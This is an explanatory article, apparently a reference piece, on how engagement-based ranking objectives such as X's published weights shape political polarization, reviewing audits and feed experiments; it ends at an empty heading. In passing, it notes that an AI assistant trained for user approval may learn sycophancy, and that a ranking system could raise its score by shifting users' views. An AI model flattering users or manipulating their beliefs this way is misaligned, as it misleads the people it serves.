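# How the Objectives of Recommender Systems and AI Assistants Affect Political Polarization

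## Ranking objectives and the kinds of polarization

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person from a collection too large to look through, such as videos on YouTube, songs on Spotify, or posts on Facebook or X. Social networks use recommender systems to build the feed, the scrolling list of posts users see when they open the app. The software scores each available post and puts the highest-scoring posts on top. The system's objective is the quantity this score represents, which its builders have set it to maximize. On most large networks, the objective is predicted engagement. Engagement means the user actions that a platform records, such as likes, replies, shares, clicks and time spent. AI assistants such as ChatGPT also have objectives, since developers train them to give answers that score well on some measure, often the approval of the people who read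 them.

Political polarization is the division of a public into opposing camps, by what people believe or by how they feel about one another. Critics of social media have argued since the 2010s that feeds built for engagement deepen this division, and researchers have tested the claim in many experiments. The results are hard to interpret without knowing which metric the feed maximised and which kind of polarization the survey measured.

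### How a feed is made

X, formerly Twitter, has disclosed more about its ranking than other social networks have, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* (2026), so it serves as the example here. When a user opens the default "For You" feed, the system first gathers candidate posts, mainly from two sources described in the documentation that X (2026) updated in May. A component named Thunder fetches recent posts by accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, searches everybody else's posts. It converts the user's history into one list of numbers and each post into another, then retrieves the posts whose numbers most closely match the user's. Filters then remove posts such as duplicates, those the user has already seen and those from blocked accounts. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), an AI-assisted reading of the code, each request involves a few thousand candidates,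 of which 50 remain after scoring and 35 are shown.

Scoring comes next. For this particular user and each particular post, a model estimates the probability of every action on a list: that the user will like the post, reply to it, repost it, report it. The model has learned to make these estimates from records of what users did with earlier posts. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

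score = sum over all actions of (weight × predicted probability of the action)

Sorting posts by such a sum is called engagement-based ranking. Most major platforms use some version of it, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted in a 2023 analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University.

The model predicts how users will behave, and the weights determine how much each predicted behaviour counts in the ranking. More accurate predictions don't show whether a behaviour is worth encouraging. The company decides that when it sets the weights, which are numbers in a configuration file. It can therefore change what its feed favours by editing one number, without retraining the model.

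Twitter first published the weights in its engagement formula in 2023, shortly after it opened part of its code on 31 March. Engineers adjusted the weights too often to keep them in the code, so Twitter released them separately. Narayanan thought they were the most important part of the disclosure, and noted that no major platform had published its engagement formula before. A like weighed 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5, while a reply that the post's author then answered weighed 75. Negative feedback (tapping "show less often", or muting or blocking the author) weighed −74, and reporting the post −369. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, Social Media Today and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* between them list these figures, along with some for clicks and video views.

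### Two posts

Take two invented posts competing for the top of one person's feed. In post A, a local councillor explains why she voted for a new road. Post B is an attack on the other party. The model gives post A a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply. It gives post B a 3% chance of each. With the other actions left out, the 2023 weights produce these scores:

- Post A: 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.005 = 0.05 + 0.0675 ≈ 0.12
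- Post B: 0.5 × 0.03 + 13.5 × 0.03 = 0.015 + 0.405 = 0.42

Post B ranks first, with about three and a half times post A's score, even though the user is more than three times as likely to press "like" on post A. The calculation doesn't include politics or tone. Post B ranks first because of the weight given to replies. Post A's lead of 7 percentage points on likes adds 0.035 to its score, while post B's lead of 2.5 points on replies adds 0.025 times the reply weight. Post A would rank first if the reply weight were below 1.4, about a tenth of the figure Twitter chose.

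A small amount of predicted negative feedback can also reverse the order. Post B leads by 0.3025, and dividing that by 74, the size of the weight on negative feedback, gives 0.0041. If the model predicts that about four more readers in a thousand will mute, block or ask for less of post B than of post A, the councillor's post A ranks first. For reports, the difference needed is less than one in a thousand. The 2023 formula could therefore hold back offensive posts, but only if readers who disliked them used these options, because a furious reply adds to a post's score.

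The weight of 75 could help post A too. If the model predicts that the councillor will answer about four in five of the replies she gets, and that the author of post B will answer none, the two posts score about the same. Whether a formula like this favours hostile posts in practice therefore depends on how people react to real posts, which the made-up probabilities above can't show.

### What X changed and published in 2026

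The 2023 ranker used hundreds of features that engineers had defined by hand, such as whether a post contained an image or how many followers its author had. The code that X released on 20 January 2026 replaces these features with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which X adapted from the Grok language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The transformer uses the sequence of posts a user has liked, replied to, shared or blocked to estimate the probability of fifteen kinds of action, including dwelling on a post, which means pausing over it while scrolling. The 2023 formula had apparently left out dwelling, and Narayanan had approved because he thought ranking by such involuntary signals amplifies "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking".

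The rebuilt algorithm still used a weighted sum, but the January release omitted the weights. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, complained that nobody could tell whether a like counted for 0.1 or for 10. heise online similarly objected that outsiders could see that a block counted against a post and a reply in its favour, but not how strongly. X's update of 15 May added a small trained model that anyone can run and code for placing advertisements, but its documentation again gave the formula without the weights. X published them on 13 August, in a release that made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026). Social Media Today listed the main weights in English. Antipov (2026) gives a fuller list and goes through the configuration in detail in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка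 в 40 раз*, published in the Russian security press.

| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author answers | 75 | not listed |
| Following the author | not listed | 4 |
| Copying the post's link | not listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (all negative feedback together) | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | as above | −58.8 |
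| Blocking the author | as above | −31.2 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 |

With the August weights, post A scores 0.075 and post B, the attack, scores 0.165. The attack still ranks higher, but its score is now 2.2 times post A's, down from 3.6 times. The number of extra "not interested" taps needed to sink it falls from four per thousand readers to two. The order still flips at a reply weight of 1.4, because the weight of a like did not change.

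Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a given viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. When the August code came out, many users divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a comment the next day to correct this. By Antipov's account of the comment, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a large weight the prediction would hardly affect the score. Even with that weight, the average report term is less than half the size of the average like term. A weight thus reflects both how much the company cares about an action and how rare the action is, and readers cannot separate the two from the table alone.

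*A Like Is Worth 0.5* also describes several adjustments made after the sum. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%, so post B would fall to 0.124 if it came from such an account, still ahead of post A. A final step spreads similar posts apart. This step matters for a balanced feed because the model scores each post without regard to the others in the batch, so the sum cannot reward a good mix. The final step does consider posts together, but it penalises similarity between them rather than political one-sidedness.

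X has kept changing its ranking weights. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (2026), tracked them across releases with the help of an AI model. He reports that the penalty for "not interested" grew in steps from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December, and that the weight for a like is now 0.708. X has also added a bonus to the reply weight for posts between people who follow each other. An experiment on X's feed in 2023 and another in late 2026 would therefore have tested different objectives under the same name. Most of the published experiments on other platforms tested objectives whose weights nobody outside the company has seen.

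Even X has not released everything. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous inventory of the August release, lists the full model's trained parameters and the advertising auction among the omissions. Without the full model, outsiders cannot work out why a user saw a particular post, but they can measure what a feed shows if they have something to compare it with.

### Amplification needs a baseline

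Amplification is the extra exposure a post gets from a ranking system compared with a stated baseline. The usual baseline is the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Suppose 1,000 of an author's followers open the app. If 300 see post B in the ranked feed and 200 would have seen it in the chronological feed, the ranking has amplified the post by 50%.

A post's exposure is not proportional to its score. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warned against concluding that their reach grew by the same factor. A higher score moves a post up, more people react to it, and their reactions change later predictions. Only the company could measure the final effect on reach. Likewise, post B's score of 0.42 against 0.12 does not mean that three and a half times as many people will see it.

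A chronological feed is not a neutral baseline either, because it favours accounts that post often and posts made shortly before the user looked. It also leaves out posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, while a ranked feed may contain many. When a study finds that ranking amplifies some kind of post, part of the difference may come from this change in the supply of posts rather than from the ranking weights.

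### Affective, ideological and perceived polarization

Suppose the people in the councillor's town rate the road on a scale from 1 (never build it) to 7 (build it now). Supporters of one party average 3 and supporters of the other average 5. A year later the averages are 2 and 6. Ideological polarization, the distance between the two groups' policy positions, has doubled from 2 points to 4. People may have changed their minds about the road, or some of its opponents may have moved from the second party to the first without anyone's opinion changing.

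Affective polarization, by contrast, is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the opposing one. It can widen even when policy positions don't change. The townspeople might agree on nearly every policy and still think that supporters of the other party aren't decent people.

Perceived polarization is how far apart people believe the groups are. If each side in the town thinks the averages are 1 and 7, the perceived distance is 6 points, while the real distance is 4. A feed could plausibly cause this error by showing the most extreme voices on each side more often than the rest, without changing anyone's own opinion of the road. The error may in turn lead to dislike, but that claim needs separate evidence.

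Disagreement is not in itself a fault. Post A is political and some readers will object to it, but a town that never saw such posts would be worse informed, even if it were calmer. An objective that reduced ideological distance by hiding contested subjects would therefore be hard to call an improvement. For this reason, most proposals aim to reduce hostility towards people on the other side, which includes contempt for them, a wish to avoid them and, at the extreme, a willingness to see them silenced or hurt. One such proposal is bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that win approval from people who usually disagree.

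### Degrees and standard deviations

The standard measure of affective polarization is the feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate a group from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 degrees (warm), with 50 as neutral. Someone who rates their own party 75 and the opposing party 25 has a gap of 50 degrees. The American National Election Studies, an academic survey of US voters, has used thermometer questions since the 1960s, so researchers can compare an experiment's result with decades of nationwide change.

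The feeling thermometer has several weaknesses. A gap of 50 degrees can shrink to 45 because people like their opponents more or because they like their own side less, and only the first looks much like reconciliation. Some experiments report the gap, while others report only the rating of the opposing party. Wording also matters, since respondents may think of party leaders when asked about "the Republican Party" but of a neighbour when asked about "people who vote Republican". A rating of 25 degrees might reflect hatred or just a low opinion of the party's record in office. Researchers need separate questions to find out whether someone would accept political violence or respect an election that the other side won, and the answers need not change when thermometer ratings do.

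Because studies use different scales, researchers often convert their results into standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. The effect size is the difference between the average of the group with the changed feed and that of the comparison group, divided by the standard deviation. If ratings of the opposing party have a standard deviation of 20 degrees and a new feed raises them by 2 degrees, the effect is 0.1 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the distribution to about the 54th percentile. However, among people whose ratings have a standard deviation of only 10 degrees, the same 2-degree change counts as 0.2 and looks twice as large.

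Detecting effects of this size requires large experiments. A simple experiment needs about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations with the usual test, and about 6,300 for an effect of 0.05. A study of a few hundred users that finds no effect therefore has not shown that there is none. The range of effects it can exclude is more informative than the finding of no effect alone.

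### The chain of claims

The complaint that engagement objectives polarize people combines several claims that require different evidence. The first is that ranking by engagement shows people more divisive posts than a chronological feed or some other baseline would. The invented reply rates for post B were based on this assumption. Researchers can test it by comparing what the same users see under each kind of ranking.

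Showing people more divisive posts might do no harm if they scroll past with their opinions intact. So the complaint also depends on a claim about influence, that seeing more of these posts makes people colder towards the other side, more extreme in their positions, or more mistaken about their opponents. To test this, researchers change the feeds of randomly chosen users and survey them afterwards. Even a very good experiment of this kind can miss system-level effects, which appear only when a whole platform switches objective. For instance, authors may learn what the new ranking rewards and post differently. A system that learns from people's reactions could also raise its own score by changing what they think.

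A ranking objective can be harmful even if no better one is available. Reformers have to name another objective and show both that it lowers hostility and that people will keep using a feed built on it. AI assistants raise a similar problem, since an assistant trained for users' approval may learn sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this makes its answers less accurate.

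The remaining claim is economic. It holds that better objectives exist, but competition for attention and advertising money keeps companies from adopting them. This claim depends largely on the others. If engagement ranking has little effect on attitudes, then companies' failure to adopt other objectives matters little for polarization. If engagement ranking does real damage and an alternative would barely reduce engagement, then commercial pressure poorly explains why platforms have not switched, and it makes more sense to examine the decisions of the people who choose the ranking weights.

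## Why optimising for engagement can favour divisive posts

In the invented example, the attack on the other party ranked above the councillor's post because the model predicted more replies to it. Real posts about political opponents also draw unusually strong reactions. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.7 million posts on Facebook and Twitter by American news outlets and members of Congress. In each post they counted the words that referred to the opposing side (the out-group), such as the names of its politicians or labels like "leftist". Each additional out-group word was associated with about 67% more shares. Words about the author's own side (the in-group) had no reliable association with shares, and each word expressing negative emotion was associated with only 14% more. On Facebook, each out-group word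 was also associated with more than twice as many "angry" reactions.

These are correlations, and the counts include any mention of opponents, hostile or not. When a liberal outlet reported Donald Trump's impeachment, his name counted as out-group language. Both platforms had also ranked the posts before most people shared them, so some posts may have been shared more because the feed showed them to more people. The pattern also changes with events. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* examined partisan accounts around two events of July 2024, the attempt to assassinate Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race. Hostility to the other side was usually the best predictor of engagement, but just after each event, solidarity with one's own side became a better predictor for accounts on the affected leader's side.

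People also react to posts by their political opponents. Marketing researchers Daniel Mochon and Janet Schwartz paid to show political posts to more than half a million Americans on Facebook. People were more likely to engage with posts for causes they opposed than with those for causes they supported. ERIM's abstract of the work, *Outrage Drives Online Users to Engage with Ideology Inconsistent Political Content*, gives the example of conservatives who see posts in favour of gun control, and names outrage as the likely reason. Tulane University's summary of the research, *Rage clicks*, mentions Kamala Harris's account on X, where many comments seem to come from people who would probably rather not follow her.

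Because of these habits, engagement-based ranking can show users more divisive posts. When a user replies angrily to an opponent's post, the system counts the reply the same way it counts a friendly one. The model then estimates a higher chance that the user will reply to similar posts, which move up the feed. The user sees more of them and has more occasions to reply. This cycle does not necessarily escalate, because a user who tires of arguing will reply less and the estimates will fall.

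### When behaviour misreports a preference

Ranking by engagement assumes that people's choices show what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference. A stated preference is what people say they want when asked. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how the two can differ using a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that the host will move it somewhere else.

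They turn the example into a mathematical model of a person scrolling through a feed. The person has an impulsive self and a considered self. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the person moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. After each item the considered self still wants more with probability q. While it does, an item brings an average value v and costs W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. Once the considered self has had enough, further items bring it nothing, but the person can't leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. On average:

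- items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- net value to the considered self = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the part with q covers the scrolling the person wanted, and the part with p covers the scrolling that followed. Suppose that v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and that nothing appeals to the impulsive self, so p is 0. The person views five items and gains 5. The platform can lengthen this session to six items by finding posts that hold the person's considered interest for longer (q = 5/6), which raises the gain to 6. It can also reach six items with more compulsive posts (p = 0.5), which lowers the gain to 4. A platform that observes only the length of the session cannot tell these cases apart. If it keeps making the posts more compulsive, sessions grow to ten items, at which point the person gains nothing. Past that point the considered self stops opening the app, and engagement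 drops to zero.

The platform in this model wants its users to be happy, so the bad outcome doesn't depend on greed. Kleinberg and colleagues also allow that some compelling posts please both selves, much as some people enjoy a salad and are glad afterwards that they ate it. The model doesn't include politics, and only evidence can settle whether people drawn to a political attack are glad afterwards that they read it.

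Angry replies don't fit the model perfectly either. Somebody may correct a false claim about their party after careful thought, and stand by the reply the next day, without wanting to see more false claims. The system still mistakenly treats this considered reply as a sign that they do.

Several studies have found a gap between what people choose and what they endorse. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished the posts that attract engagement from the posts that an ideal feed would put first. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People chose the first kind more often and enjoyed them more, but afterwards they felt that their time had been less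 well spent and were less inclined to use the service again.

Stated preferences are also flawed. People lose nothing by answering a survey inaccurately, and they may give the answer that flatters them. It makes sense to treat survey answers as a second measurement alongside behaviour, rather than as the truth about what people want.

### An audit of Twitter's feed

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed and with users' own survey answers. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Participants could take part up to four times and gave 1,730 sets of answers in total.

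Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their ranked feed while an overlay hid them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. The participant then saw both sets mixed in random order. For every tweet, they said which emotions the author expressed, which emotions they felt themselves, whether the tweet was political, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile towards the other side, and whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about people on the left and on the right.

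The table gives the main differences between the feeds in standard deviations. A positive number means that the ranked feed scored higher.

| Measure | Ranked feed minus chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
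| Partisanship (distance from the political centre) | +0.24 |
| Feelings towards the reader's own side | +0.08 |
| Feelings towards the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The preprint that Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) posted under the same title also contains the underlying averages. About 8.5 of every 100 tweets in the chronological feed expressed hostility towards political opponents, compared with about 11.6 in the ranked feed. Ranking added about three hostile tweets per hundred, an increase of 36%. Some of this increase could come from the ranked feed containing more political tweets, since non-political tweets were counted as free of hostility. But the political tweets in the ranked feed were also more likely to be hostile: 46% expressed hostility towards opponents, compared with 38%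 in the chronological feed.

Participants wanted the political tweets that Twitter's ranking system selected slightly less than those in the chronological feed, which showed the newest tweets from accounts they followed. If "no" counts as −1, "indifferent" as 0 and "yes" as 1, the selected political tweets averaged 0.47 and the chronological ones averaged 0.52. Both averages are about halfway between indifference and approval, so participants did not reject the selected tweets. But this is a poor result for a system that had access to each user's history and had kept people on the site for longer in Twitter's internal tests.

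About 77% of the participants were Democrats or leaned that way, and the sample was younger than Twitter users in general. The main political effects still appeared among left-leaning and right-leaning participants separately, except that only those on the right felt warmer towards their own side. Some of the difference between the feeds may also be due to posts by strangers, which the chronological feed left out. The question about feelings measured a reaction to one tweet just after reading it, so it cannot show whether there was a lasting change in anyone's opinion of the other party.

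### A feed built from stated preferences

Milli and colleagues also simulated an alternative feed. From the roughly twenty tweets each participant had judged, they kept the ten that the participant most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. This feed had fewer partisan tweets and less anger, sadness, anxiety and hostility than Twitter's ranking.

However, almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common, so a Democrat would have seen many fewer Republican attacks on Democrats but about as many Democratic attacks on Republicans. Compared with Twitter's ranking, the simulated feed also made no detectable difference to how tweets made readers feel about either side.

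Such a feed could strengthen an echo chamber, where people mostly see views they already hold. Engagement ranking instead showed people more posts from the other side, along with more hostility. In the ranked feed, 16% of political tweets came from the reader's political opponents, compared with 11% in the chronological feed.

By contrast, an earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues found that ranking by engagement gave people more posts from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preference did. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own party deliberately as well as by reflex. If they are right, asking people what they want will not by itself make their feeds fairer to their opponents.

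The simulation had only twenty tweets to work with, and engagement ranking had already chosen about half of them, so civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. It also used answers that participants had already given, whereas a platform has such answers for very few posts and would have to predict the rest. Many tweets tied because there were only three possible answers. One variant broke these ties in favour of tweets without hostility, which greatly reduced the hostile content without giving readers more tweets from their own side.

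### Users' values and the posts X promotes

A later study compared X's ranking with people's values instead of their opinions of individual posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, recruited 715 active X users in the United States in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They scored each participant's values on a list of 19 that psychologists use across cultures, including caring, tradition and hedonism. A browser extension collected posts by the accounts each participant followed and recorded which of those posts X promoted in the "For You" feed. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. The comparison covered only followed accounts, so posts from other accounts could not distort it the way they may have distorted the Twitter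 audit.

The researchers ranked the 19 values by their importance to each participant, and again by how strongly X promoted posts expressing them. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. Posts by followed accounts matched participants' values moderately well (0.30). Among those posts, X slightly favoured ones expressing values that mattered less to participants (−0.15). The mismatch was stronger among Democrats (−0.23) than among Republicans (−0.04). A second study found a similar mismatch among Democrats (−0.20), but a very slight match among Republicans (0.04).

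*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reported a weaker version of the same result. When participants set up feeds according to their own values, the order of posts was unrelated to the order in their engagement feeds.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies cause the mismatch. Republicans and Democrats mainly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. Replies showed hardly any match among Republicans (0.06) and a slight mismatch among Democrats (−0.07). Only 6.8% of interactions were replies, but Twitter's 2023 formula gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. At those weights, replies would add about as much to posts' scores as all other interactions combined if those were all reposts, and twice as much if they were all likes. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) quotes the study's senior author, Michael Bernstein, as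 saying that platforms misinterpret all engagement as "a kind of desire for more".

The evidence for the mismatch is much stronger than the evidence for its cause. The data on participants' own interactions cover 961 events from 149 people. If 6.8% of those events were replies, the argument about replies depends on about 65 replies, divided between two parties. The weights date from 2023 and the feeds from 2024, when X was not publishing its weights. Nobody tested the effect of changing the reply weight, and the researchers say their explanation still needs a causal test.

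The party gap has other possible explanations. X most strongly promoted posts expressing rule-following, security and tradition, and demoted those about caring and the protection of nature. If Republicans care more about tradition and Democrats more about nature, the gap would appear even if the system had learned nothing from replies. Epstein told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026) that X might have more right-wing content overall, or that Democrats might engage more with posts they disagree with, but declined to guess between these explanations.

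The headline also overstates the study's findings, because the study measured values, not hostility. A calm post about tradition can clash with a reader's values without being ragebait (a post written to make people angry). The older Twitter audit is more direct evidence on whether ranking selects hostile posts.

### X's July 2026 change to replies

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the study's account of X was out of date, but he confirmed part of the explanation. In a statement printed by 404 Media, he said that predicted replies had been the largest contributor to ragebait in people's feeds, and that X knew angry replies brought people more of it. He said that in July X gave the reply prediction "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", which cut ragebait by about 90%. His account of the past problem is more credible than his claim to have fixed it, since he had little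 reason to invent a fault in his own product.

He had described the change more modestly at the time. In his 13 July announcement, quoted in Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026), he called it a "small tweak" to show posts more often to mutuals, people who follow each other. He said the algorithm had been missing data about mutuals, which made reply sections feel like a battleground among strangers. Yet *x algorithm*, a copy of X's documentation from May, already lists mutual follows among the data the system loads. Perhaps X had the data but did not yet use it to weight replies.

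The size of the boost is uncertain too. In December Mick put the weight of a reply between mutuals at 20. If the ordinary reply weight is still the 5 that X published in August, replies to friends' posts get four times the usual weight, and Bier's "15x" may have meant 15 extra points. If the reader and the councillor from the earlier example follow each other, a reply weight of 20 gives her post a score of 0.15, still below the attack's 0.165. A weight of 75 (15 times 5) gives it 0.425, well above the attack. Either boost would also raise the attack's score if a friend had written it.

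To check the 90% figure, outsiders would first need X's definition of ragebait. In the 2023 audit, cutting hostile tweets by 90% would have left about one per hundred, far fewer than the 8.5 per hundred in the chronological feed. So either X counted something much narrower, or the feed had changed a lot since then. X would also have to release results from a randomised test that gave the boost to some users but not others during the same weeks. Raters who didn't know which group a feed came from could then judge the posts. Comparing June with August would not be enough, because the news and X's other settings also changed. Outsiders can tell from the public code that a boost exists, but not what it did to real feeds, because X has withheld the full model.

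X has since gone further, at least in its code. Mick reports that in November it added labels for posts that fish for replies, with a note that predicted replies to these posts do not count in the ranking. By early December the system was looking up the labels for the top 200 candidate posts, but the public code is missing a switch that would confirm the penalty. Because the labels target posts that push people to reply, they might not apply to a sincere attack that enrages its readers.

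### Do users choose this content themselves?

People find hostile politics without the help of a ranking system. Milli and colleagues point to studies in which viewers of extreme YouTube channels often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites, although critics had earlier blamed YouTube's recommendations for leading them there. The blog post *signal boost autumn 2025* (2025) argues more broadly that politics is poisonous on Bluesky and Truth Social even though their feeds are chronological.

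The Twitter audit partly supports these objections. The chronological feed contained nearly three quarters as many hostile tweets as the ranked one, and all of these came through accounts the participants followed. This suggests that switching to a chronological feed would not remove most of the hostility.

Follow choices cannot explain the rest, because the comparison already takes them into account. Users said they wanted the ranked feed's political tweets slightly less, which suggests that they did not want the extra hostility. Their follow choices could not show this, because following an account brings both its calm and its angry posts. People also tend to follow accounts that the feed has shown them, so years of engagement ranking may have shaped what appears in the chronological feed. If so, the audit may understate the effect of ranking.

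The objection is harder to dismiss for attacks on the other side, because these stayed about as common when participants' own answers decided the order as they were under engagement ranking. The criticism that engagement ranking shows people posts they would reject on reflection therefore applies mainly to attacks on their own side.

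## Whether what a feed shows changes political attitudes

In the 2023 Twitter audit, the political tweets in the ranked feed made readers feel worse about the other side, at least briefly. Experiments that last days or months can test whether such feelings persist after people stop scrolling.

The main experiments of this kind compared different feeds, which may be why their results seem to contradict one another. On Facebook and Instagram in 2020, changes to the feed did not change political attitudes. On X in 2023, a change of feed moved some users' opinions to the right. On X in 2024, changes to the feed made people warmer or colder towards the opposing party. Some researchers replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, or gave a ranked feed to people who had not been using one. Others showed users fewer posts from sources that shared their politics, or moved only the hostile posts.

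### Switching ranking off

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worked with academic researchers on a set of experiments during the 2020 US presidential election. Meta could not block the results, and the academics took no money from the company and had the final say on the analysis. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one experiment, in which randomly chosen volunteers on both platforms got a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December while a comparison group kept the ranked feed.

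The volunteers spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. But after three months their political attitudes, including affective polarization, had not detectably changed.

*Reshares on social media amplify political news* describes another experiment led by Guess, which removed posts that users had reshared from other accounts. According to the Niskanen Center's podcast interview with Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, neither experiment changed political attitudes.

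Moving existing users to a chronological feed did not make them less polarized within three months. The results are less informative about whether something in the ranked feed does harm, because the chronological feed showed users less incivility but more politics and dubious news, and these changes could have offset each other.

### Facebook's emergency measures

Facebook's ranked feed, which served as the comparison, also changed partway through the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency "break glass" changes to the feed around the election to make false claims of voter fraud less visible. The original article did not report these changes.

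Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Meta's data to count views of more than a thousand news outlets. From election day on 3 November until early March, untrustworthy outlets' share of views was about 24% lower than usual. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency measures may account for a considerable part of that difference.

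For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the ranked feed had 59. If the measures had removed 24% of the untrustworthy posts the ranked feed would otherwise have contained, it would have had roughly 78 without them, still 22% fewer than the chronological feed. The measures also began almost six weeks into the thirteen-week experiment, so they could not have affected all of it. On the other hand, a surge of election rumours may have hidden part of their effect, and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. On these figures, the objection makes the original finding about misinformation smaller but does not reverse it.

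Bagchi and colleagues measured news sources, not attitudes, so the consequences for polarization are harder to work out. If the emergency measures made the ranked feed milder than normal, the experiment may have understated the harm that normal ranking does. The like-minded sources experiment, described below, ran on the same dates, so both of its groups probably had this milder ranking too.

Guess and colleagues responded to the critique in an eLetter published with it, according to Courthouse News. They had already acknowledged in their original article that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly, but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. The problem could arise without any concealment because the company was free to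 change the product being tested after the researchers had registered their plans.

### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

Another experiment in the Meta project tested whether people grow more extreme in echo chambers. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) first measured how common echo chambers were among all adult Facebook users in the United States. The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, Pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. About one user in five got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

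The researchers then moved posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of randomly chosen users for three months. The experiment had 23,377 participants, including the comparison group. Like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of what the users with altered feeds saw. Less than half of the freed space went to sources from the other side, which rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and the rest went to sources with no clear leaning.

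The researchers detected no change in any of the eight main measures of attitudes, which included affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The eighth, on voting and opinions of candidates, was 0.056 standard deviations toward stronger party loyalty, but wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. None of the 272 estimates for subgroups, such as people with extreme views or little political knowledge, was significant either.

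This is strong evidence against demoting like-minded sources as a remedy, but the change barely reduced hostile content. The researchers demoted everything that like-minded sources posted, whether or not it was political, and political posts made up only 6.9% of the median Facebook user's feed. Uncivil posts fell from 3.15% of views to 2.81%, or about one fewer a day. Participants also partly offset the change because they were more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

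For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues only reduced like-minded content, and they warn that increasing it might have a larger effect. Liu and colleagues did add slanted content in a 2025 paper, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a video site they built to resemble YouTube, recommending balanced videos to some and politically slanted videos to others. Even heavily slanted recommendations had limited effects on participants' policy attitudes. But the exposure was brief, so the experiments don't measure the effect of years of slanted recommendations.

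### Switching ranking on

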